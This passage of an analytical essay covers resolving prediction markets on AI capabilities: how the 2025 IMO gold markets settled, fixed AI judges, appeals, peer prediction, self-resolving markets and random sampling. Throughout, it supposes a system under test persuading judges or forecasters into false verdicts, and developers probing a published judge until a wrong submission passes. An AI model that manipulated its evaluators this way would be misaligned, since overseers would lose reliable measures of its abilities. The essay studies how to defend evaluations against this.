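The companies also disagreed about procedure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had delayed its announcement because the Olympiad's board wanted independent experts to verify all AI results first. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. He also said the Olympiad had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest that used Lean, but had never offered one in ordinary language. A forecasting question that required an "official" result would have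 excluded OpenAI's score, however good the proofs were.

### How the markets settled

Traders had been betting for years on whether an AI would win a gold medal. After July 2025 they mostly agreed about what the systems had done, but their markets still resolved differently.

Polymarket users traded about $1 million on whether any AI would get a gold medal at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. The criteria named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which are competitions with their own conditions. The Grand Challenge, for example, required developers to make their system open source before the first day of the Olympiad, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had done this. In the last trades, a yes share cost 0.1 cents and a no share 99.9 cents, so the market almost certainly settled no, and anyone still holding yes shares would have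 lost their stake despite being right about AI's mathematical ability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in a 2021 discussion of the Grand Challenge with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could prevent a yes resolution even if an AI had the capability. His remark appears in the description of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market based on their disagreement.

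The full terms of Kalshi's contract, in *IMOAI*, required an AI to win one of the same two competitions, the Grand Challenge or the AIMO prize. But according to the rules summary on Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, the market would resolve yes if an AI won the gold medal, so traders who read only the summary were forecasting a different event.

The Manifold market instead relied on two people, Christiano and Yudkowsky. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their forecasts as less than 8% for Christiano and more than 16% for Yudkowsky. The market would resolve yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems, until Christiano replied that he would count only the 2025 contest. A named person, unlike a prize website, can clear up an ambiguity like this before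 it affects the verdict. After OpenAI's announcement, the price rose to 93%.

Accepting either man's word makes a yes easier to get. If each would accept a wrong claim 10% of the time, and they judged independently, at least one would accept it 19% of the time. Yudkowsky also stood to gain credit from a yes. A yes from Christiano would have been better evidence, because he had forecast that a gold medal was unlikely.

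Two other Manifold markets left the decision to their authors. *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* covered several school olympiads and settled yes for mathematics. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* settled no on 29 July, because no public model had come close to gold in tests by MathArena, a project that tries models on recent competition problems. The market's author also allowed for an appeal. If someone found a way to prompt one of those models to win gold on the 2025 problems, and the same prompts worked about as well in 2026, the author would refund yes bettors twice what they would have won.

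The no on public models was reasonable, but it answered a different question. Polymarket's apparent no is harder to defend, because the first sentence of its market description covered *any* AI and only the choice of sources narrowed it. Polymarket still reused the wording and both sources for *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, where traders have paid 82 cents for a yes. They may expect an AI to win one of the two prizes this time, or expect token holders to interpret the same wording differently.

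### An AI judge fixed in advance

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants to remove human discretion from the final verdict. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, he proposes that whoever creates a market should choose an exact version of a language model to judge it, and the exact prompt. A blockchain, a shared record that nobody can quietly alter, would store both choices. Traders could inspect the judge before betting, and nobody could change the rules later. The model would have no tokens or bets, and nobody could bribe it. Hall advises a16z, which invests in cryptocurrency businesses, so he isn't disinterested either.

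Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes but argues that traders can allow for predictable ones. This is a good argument about fairness between traders. It is less helpful to someone who reads the price to learn about the system, because false acceptances inflate the price even when traders expect them.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that their AI agents resolve questions correctly about 95% of the time, with an error rate between 1.6% and 9.8%. The agents resolved 1,499 questions for the forecasting company FutureSearch. Three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and gave verdicts, and a fourth, based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, joined in when they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors.

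Always answering no would have been right about 70% of the time, because most of the events didn't happen. Two of the agents' four errors were on questions they should have annulled because the named source had not published the data. The Gemini agents on their own would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, although Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. An AI resolver with this bias against annulling would be most dangerous when the evidence is missing, because it would give a verdict anyway.

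The agents also seem to have shared mistakes. Two of them had identical prompts and disagreed on only 70 questions, while the third had a different prompt and disagreed with each of the others on about 100. If their errors were independent, disagreements this rare would imply that at least two of the three were wrong together on fewer than one question in 200, but the expert found errors in 4 of 100 final verdicts. That sample is small, but Bosse and colleagues also describe a question about American sanctions that the Gemini agents got wrong because they treated a lack of search results as proof that nothing had happened, and adding more copies of the same model would not have helped.

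The questions covered subjects such as regulation, court cases and hurricanes, where the answer has usually been published. AI skill was not one of the main topics. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so automation saves a lot of work on thousands of routine questions but very little on one important question about superhuman ability.

Fixing the judge does not make its sources accurate. Hours before a Polymarket question closed, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, changed its online map to show, falsely, that Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The market had already resolved yes by the time the institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member. An AI judge that trusted the map would have made the same mistake. A system under test has an easier way to mislead an AI judge than altering its sources, because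 a plausible explanation can be enough.

Publishing the model and prompt also lets a developer practise against the judge in private. If a fixed judge accepts 1% of wrong submissions, a developer who tries 300 different ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted. The organisers could reduce this risk by keeping part of the prompt secret until the deadline and publishing a cryptographic hash of it beforehand, so that people can later check that it wasn't changed, but traders would then know less about the judge before they bet.

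Choosing the model early also means that it will be older than the system it judges, by four years if the organisers choose it in 2026 for a question that closes in 2030. Replacing it with a newer model would narrow the gap but give up the main advantage of fixing the judge in advance.

The judge may also be related to the system. Two models from the same company may have learned from similar data and may make the same mistakes, even without collusion. Suppose an unrelated judge accepts 10% of the system's wrong claims. If a related judge shares 40% of the system's mistakes, accepts all of those, and accepts 10% of the rest, it accepts 46% of the wrong claims. A judge from another company should do better, but the organisers still need to check this with planted items, because most large models learn from much of the same text.

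### Rules to agree on before a dispute

A right of appeal can raise the false acceptance rate if only one side uses it. Suppose a panel accepts 10% of wrong claims, and a developer who loses can always ask for a second, independent panel whose verdict replaces the first. A wrong claim then succeeds 19% of the time. If either side can appeal, and the majority of three independent panels then decides, it succeeds only about 3% of the time. Panels that read the same persuasive argument will not be independent, so the later panels should see the evidence before they see any arguments for overturning the verdict.

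The criteria should also specify who may appeal, on what grounds and by when. Kalshi's Olympiad contract let it start a review "at its sole discretion", so traders had no right to one. The minerals vote suggests that organisers should also announce a vote several days ahead and extend it automatically if there is an intervention in the last hours.

Annulling a question is appropriate when nobody can establish the answer, and the criteria can set a numerical threshold for this. For a panel that uses planted items, they might require annulment if s − f, the gap between the judges' true and false acceptance rates, falls below 0.3. But neither side should be able to force an annulment when it expects to lose. If a developer withdraws its system halfway through a test, it is better to count this as a failure to demonstrate the skill than to annul the question.

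Sources need a ranking, because two acceptable ones can disagree. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. As Hall recounts, traders with more than $6 million at stake then argued over whether to settle the question by official information or credible reporting. A question about AI skill might rank a named independent test first, a repeat of that test by another laboratory second, and a panel third. If the first source disappeared, as OpenAI's persuasion rating did, the lower-ranked ones would replace it.

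A short waiting period would have helped with both the Oscars and the map of Myrnohrad. If the criteria use the figure the source shows a week after first publication, the source's staff have time to correct an honest mistake or notice tampering. Kalshi's Olympiad terms ignored any revision made after the contract expired. That pays traders sooner, but any error not corrected by then still determines the payout.

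Judges should disclose whether they work for the developer, have bet on the question, or have used the system, and especially whether they have discussed the claim with it. The organisers can publish these disclosures alongside the votes instead of excluding everyone who has used a popular system, which might leave only people who know little about AI. Suppose seven of ten judges vote yes, and those seven are exactly the ones who had discussed the claim with the system. If the discussions had nothing to do with the votes, this exact match would occur less than 1% of the time. The system may have persuaded them, or people who already admired it may have been more likely to consult it. Either way, the organisers would have good reason to ask judges who had not discussed the claim with the system to look at the evidence again.

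## Forecasting when the verdict may be wrong or never come

Rules for panels and appeals make a wrong verdict less likely, but forecasters must forecast long before anyone knows how well those rules worked. They need to estimate separately whether the system has the superhuman skill and whether the judges will rule that it does, because traders earn money from the verdict while most readers want to know about the skill.

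### Reading a price of 60 cents

Suppose a contract on superhuman strategic advice trades at 60 cents and the judges accept 90% of correct claims. The result of the earlier formula, p = (V − f)/(s − f), then depends heavily on f.

| False acceptance rate f | Chance that the system has the skill |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63% |
| 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 25% |

The price alone doesn't show which row is right, because it depends on two unknowns. Traders who think the skill is likely and the judges are strict can arrive at the same 60 cents as traders who think the skill is unlikely and the judges are easy to persuade. If s is 0.90, the price implies only that the chance of the skill is at most 67%.

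Forecasters have to learn about f from somewhere else, such as the panel's record on planted items.

Some questions never get a verdict, which can also distort measures of forecast accuracy. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) examined 6,475 play-money markets on whether people would achieve their own goals. About 8% ended without a yes or no. In the rest, the last prices overestimated success by an average of 4.5 percentage points. If all the missing verdicts had been no, the overestimate would have been 7.9 points, and if they had all been yes, it would have disappeared.

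A question about superhuman skill may be least likely to get a verdict when the system is most capable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system has the skill. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the organisers will annul the question because the judges can't follow the work. If it doesn't, that chance is only 10%. Traders get their money back after an annulment, so they care only about the cases that reach a verdict, and in those cases the chance that the system has the skill is 19%. The fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the judges find the skill would therefore be 19 cents, even if the judges never made a mistake.

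Some markets don't refund traders promptly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, notes that a poorly defined market with no recognised winner will not settle.

### Predicting another group's forecast

A platform could ask forecasters for both estimates, but it can't reward accuracy about a fact that nobody ever learns. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say:

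1. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that don't communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the same question, such as whether a system gives better strategic advice than the best consultants.
3. Each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median.

If the other group's median is 40%, a forecaster who said 45% earns more than one who said 70%, whatever the truth is.

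Karger and colleagues use an example about pandemic deaths over the next century to explain why this might produce honest work. Anna, Bob and Charlie each win a prize if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. All three numbers are stable points of agreement, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that everyone who does it expects the others to reach the same answer. Then 500 million is the only stable choice. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

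To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast Covid cases, oil prices and other quantities that would be known a few weeks later. One group competed for bonuses for accuracy. A second, the reciprocal scoring group, competed to match the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. The third had a lottery but no incentive for accuracy. The groups' median error scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. On a second measure, which also covered how uncertain people said they were, the scores were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32. Reciprocal scoring was clearly better than no incentive, and equal to or slightly worse than scoring against the truth.

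Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that these participants were not predicting their equals. They could reasonably assume that superforecasters knew more than they did, so trying to be accurate was an obvious way to match the superforecasters' answers. Two equally skilled groups might behave differently. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how Covid policies would affect deaths. The teams largely agreed, but their estimates can't be checked against what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't adopt.

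The method can also discourage people from using information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

That remedy becomes a problem when the system is persuasive, because a team that freely shares articles will also share the system's arguments. Suppose a memo convinces most members of both groups that the chance of superhuman skill is 80%. A member who finds the flaw in the memo and privately believes the chance is 30% will earn the most by answering 80%.

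Scoring against a crowd has the same weakness. *ForecastBench* (2024) scores forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, on the grounds that crowds tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. That is reasonable for an election, but if the question is settled by a panel that is easy to persuade, the crowd will tend towards the panel's verdict, which may be wrong.

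### Scoring judges against each other

Organisers can also compare people's answers directly. In the simplest version, they pay two people if their answers match. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but writes "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

Suppose a panel judges strategic memos, 10% of which are excellent. Each judge independently likes 80% of the excellent memos and 20% of the others. A judge who likes a memo should expect a second judge to like it only 38% of the time, because most memos that a judge likes are not excellent. If the organisers pay judges for agreeing with each other, she can expect to earn more by saying she dislikes it.

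Peer prediction removes this temptation by treating each judge's answer as a forecast of another judge's answer. "Like" becomes a forecast of a 38% chance that the second judge likes the memo, and "dislike" becomes a forecast of 22%. The organisers count the second judge's answer as 1 for "like" and 0 for "dislike", and the first judge's penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and that number. A judge who likes the memo expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says so and 0.27 if she lies. A judge who dislikes it expects 0.17 if she is honest and 0.20 if she lies.

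The calculation requires the organisers to know how common excellent memos are and how often judges like each kind. It also assumes the other judges are honest. If the judges all agree to dislike every memo, each gets a penalty of only 0.05, compared with an average of 0.19 when everyone is honest.

People do find such loopholes. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had online workers play a very simple peer prediction game many times. The workers soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while workers on fixed pay answered more honestly. The comparison favours fixed pay, because honesty took no effort in that game. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran another experiment in which participants could do extra work to get better evidence. Those who bet on other people's answers did more of this work than those on fixed pay, but less than those who bet on the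 truth.

If a system is persuasive, judges can agree on a wrong verdict without colluding. Suppose a judge has found a serious flaw in a memo but expects the memo to have persuaded everyone else. Her expected penalty is 0.61 if she says "dislike" and 0.38 if she goes along with the others. The scoring rule treats the others' agreement as independent evidence of quality, although the same memo persuaded them all.

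More elaborate methods relax some of the assumptions. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, also asks each person to predict how others will answer, so the organisers don't need to know the background rates. But most tests of it simply told participants that honesty would earn them the most. This often made answers more honest, but it is weak evidence that the scoring itself works. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, partly because participants rarely understand them. Lehmann also thinks simply asking people usually works well enough that new methods should have to beat it.

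### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that needs no resolver. It works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own.
2. After each forecast, a random draw may close the market.
3. The last forecast settles the market. Earlier traders gain if they moved the price towards it and lose if they moved it away.
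4. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because they are too close to the end for the scoring to work properly.

If the organisers want about 40 scored traders and pay the last ten a flat fee, they close the market with probability 1/50 after each forecast. Suppose a trader buys a contract at 40 cents because she has good evidence of the system's skill. If later traders find more such evidence and the last forecast is 70%, her contract pays 70 cents.

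The last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should know more than any of the earlier traders. One of them might try to mislead the last trader with an extreme forecast, but enough independent evidence from the traders in between will outweigh it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each trader then does best by being honest if the others are honest too. The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have separate pieces of evidence.

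*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) observes that the last trader is extremely powerful, and that the random closing time matters because it stops anyone from knowing they are last. A known closing time can invite manipulation. *SoK* cites evidence consistent with price manipulation just before short-term Bitcoin prediction markets settled. *Carroll Mechanisms* also expects that a self-resolving market open to anyone would be hard to run. The proof assumes each trader takes part only once, but one person or AI system could open many accounts online.

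A more basic criticism is that nothing may tie the price to the truth. In an ordinary market, a trader who knows that the price is wrong can buy or sell, wait for the truth and collect. Here she collects only if later traders agree with her. Lehmann calls a closely related design a bubble without a fundamental value. Srinivasan and colleagues reply to part of this criticism. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody improves on it or earns anything, so traders do better when they reveal real evidence. But a false argument that arrives halfway through can also move the price, and traders who followed it early will profit.

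Suppose traders think there is a 30% chance that the system has the skill, and then a memo from the system gives evidence that should double the odds. The right forecast is now 46%. But if five traders read the same memo and each treats it as new evidence, they double the odds five times and the price reaches 93%. Traders in an ordinary market can make this mistake too, but they will eventually lose money by it because the market settles on what actually happened.

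The experimental evidence is thin. In a 2020 experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn from their own draws and the market price. Self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, although many participants failed a test of whether they understood the rules. In an earlier experiment by Slamka and colleagues, with only 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one and, on yes-or-no questions, no better than chance. Srinivasan and colleagues call for their own design to be tested.

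Another design would reward persuasion. Osipov and Osipov (2022), in *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence*, propose a play-money market that settles by a random draw. If the final price is 70 cents, "yes" wins with probability 70%. An expert who thinks the price is too low can buy, then publish their reasons to raise it. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) argues that such a market could organise large research projects, since people would share what they know. This is attractive when good reasons are the most convincing ones, but a trader with a superhuman persuader would have an incentive to buy first and then use it to push up the price.

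### Checking a random few

When finding the truth is possible but very expensive, the organisers don't have to settle every question. Suppose a system makes 500 pricing recommendations to a chain of shops, and a proper trial of each costs $20,000. Testing them all would cost $10 million. The organisers can instead ask forecasters to predict all 500 results, then pick ten recommendations at random and test only those, for $200,000.

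Each forecast has only a 2% chance of being scored, but Lehmann notes that this doesn't change which answer is best. If a forecaster believes a recommendation has a 30% chance of working, answering 30% still maximises her expected score. The organisers can make the prizes 50 times larger to keep the average reward the same, though people who dislike risk may still put in less effort. Forecasters also must not know beforehand which questions the organisers will check.

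In one small trial, forecasters predicted the judgments of a researcher known for checking factual claims in books. She took ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, spent three minutes on a first estimate of each, then studied eight of them, chosen at random, for six hours in total. A group of 19 people interested in forecasting scored, on average, about the same as giving 70% to a true claim. Her own first estimates and the forecasts by online workers scored about as badly as giving 5% to a true claim.

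The group's time cost about 20% more than hers, so the method didn't save money on ten claims. It might save money on a hundred, because she would still have to study only a few. The trial was also exploratory. Before reaching her conclusions, she read the sources the forecasters had found, with their opinions removed, so the forecasters may have influenced the judgments they were predicting.

Randomly rechecking questions can reveal errors that an automatic resolver misses. An expert rechecked 100 questions for Bosse and colleagues and found three that should have been annulled. They estimate that 3.9% of all their questions should have been annulled (interval 1.1% to 8.4%). That is about 58 questions (16 to 126), while the automatic resolver had annulled five.

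Sampling protects against a persuasive system only if the expensive check is harder to influence than the cheap one. Honest forecasts of a single evaluator's verdict will account for her likely mistakes, including any that forecasters expect the system to persuade her to make. Testing ten recommendations in real trials avoids this problem. But sampling still needs many similar cases, so it would help little with a single decision about whether to leave a market.

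### Forecasts from before the system arrived

The system can't have influenced forecasts that people recorded before they had used it or read anything it wrote. But those forecasts leave out what people could legitimately have learned from its results, and a forecast from three years earlier may be badly out of date.

Forecasters can partly solve this by stating in advance how they would respond to new evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a planned system will be a superhuman strategist. She writes down that she would raise this to 60% if the system won a particular forecasting tournament and lower it to 15% if it didn't. These figures are consistent if she gives the system a one-in-three chance of winning. When the tournament ends, the organisers can look up her forecast for that result, and nothing the system has said since she wrote it down can change it. She can't anticipate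 every kind of evidence, though, and she may have misjudged how strong the evidence from a win would be.

Organisers could also show two groups the same test results but give only one group the system's arguments. They could then use the median of the group that did not see the arguments as the reference for reciprocal scoring, or run a separate market for each group. Srinivasan and colleagues consider isolated markets that settle each other, but they prefer a single market because each isolated market collects only part of the evidence.

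If the group that reads the arguments says 70% and the other says 40%, the difference may come from persuasion or from good reasons. Planted items with known answers can show which group tends to be more accurate. Without that check, assuming the uninfluenced group is right would be a mistake, and scoring everyone against it would encourage people to ignore sound arguments as well as misleading ones. As a system becomes popular, it will also be harder to find experts whose opinions it hasn't influenced through colleagues or the press.

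### Several indicators of one skill

Since no single question captures strategic skill, forecasters can follow several whose weaknesses differ.

| Indicator | Main weakness | How persuasion could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on live forecasting questions | They test prediction more than the choice of a plan | Hardly at all |
| Profits of shops assigned at random to the system's advice | They cover only small decisions | Owners may follow convincing advice more closely |
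| Consultants' ratings of unsigned memos | Consultants may not recognise a strategy better than their own | Directly |
| The share of client companies that renew their contracts | Clients may stay for other reasons | Directly |

The number of indicators matters much less than whether they can fail for the same reason. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance the system has the skill, and that a system with the skill passes every indicator. A system without the skill has a 30% chance of persuading everyone involved and so passing every indicator. If it doesn't persuade them, it has a 10% chance of passing each indicator by luck.

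After one pass, the chance that the system has the skill rises from 30% to 54%. After ten passes it is 59%, and further passes, however many, would not raise it noticeably, because the extra indicators nearly rule out luck but don't rule out persuasion. If the organisers instead combine one of these indicators with a test that is immune to persuasion and that a system without the skill passes 10% of the time, passing both raises the chance to 92%.

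Averages of forecasts have a similar problem, because they give too much weight to information that many forecasters share. Palley and Soll tried to correct for this by also asking people to predict their peers' forecasts. According to Lehmann, this helped in artificial tasks but reduced errors by only about 1% for basketball games. Organisers will probably gain more from finding a different kind of evidence than from improving how they average forecasts.

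Researchers can measure how informative an indicator is likely to be before they know the result. Suppose a forecaster at 30% thinks a test is equally likely to come out either way, and would move to 50% after a pass and 10% after a failure. She then expects the test to move her forecast by 20 points. A test with a 1% chance of a result that would take her to 90% would move her forecast by only about 1.2 points on average.

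In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure based on the same idea to find questions whose answers would help forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and wrote 75 questions about earlier events that would change the interviewees' minds. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would shift their own forecasts. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025).

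Eight people is a small sample, and the measure depends on how forecasters expect to react to the evidence, which may differ from how they should react. If they expect an expert panel's praise to impress them, the panel will seem informative even when a system can easily persuade it. But the method could help organisers discover that the answer to a popular question about superhuman skill would change hardly anyone's mind.

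Conditional questions also need careful reading, because a condition can predict an outcome without causing it. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates during the pandemic. Forecasters who think masks save lives might still predict more deaths if a government imposes a mandate, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. Similarly, companies that hire an AI strategist may make higher profits because successful companies can afford one. Such forecasts can still help find a useful warning sign, but they will mislead readers who take them as a measure of how good the advice is.

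Organisers can avoid the problem by recruiting two panels, one that will read the system's arguments and one that won't, and announcing that a coin toss will choose which panel gives the verdict. Traders would have a separate market for each panel, with refunds in the market for the panel that isn't chosen. If the prices are 69 cents and 41 cents, traders expect the arguments to make a large difference to the verdict, though they may still disagree about whether the arguments would improve it.

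### Will the verdict stand?

Organizers can also ask forecasters whether a later investigation will overturn the verdict. Suppose the main contract trades at 60 cents, and traders think an investigation would overturn a yes 35% of the time and a no 5% of the time. If the investigation always finds the truth, the chance that the system has the skill is 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 41%, which can't be calculated from the main price alone.

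A low price for a reversal may only mean that an investigation is unlikely. If traders give a yes verdict a 10% chance of reversal, but the chance of an investigation is only 25%, they may believe the verdict has a 40% chance of being wrong. The organisers can refund the companion contract if there is no investigation, so its price reflects only cases where there is one. They should also schedule the investigation in advance or choose at random which verdicts to reopen. Otherwise, people will mostly investigate verdicts that already look doubtful, and the price will overstate how often verdicts are wrong.

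As with appeals, the later investigators will rarely reverse a wrong verdict unless they have evidence other than the arguments that persuaded the first panel. To judge strategic advice, they could compare the five-year results of companies that the organisers had randomly assigned to the system or to human consultants. Traders would then have to wait five years for their money, and many would probably rather bet on something else.
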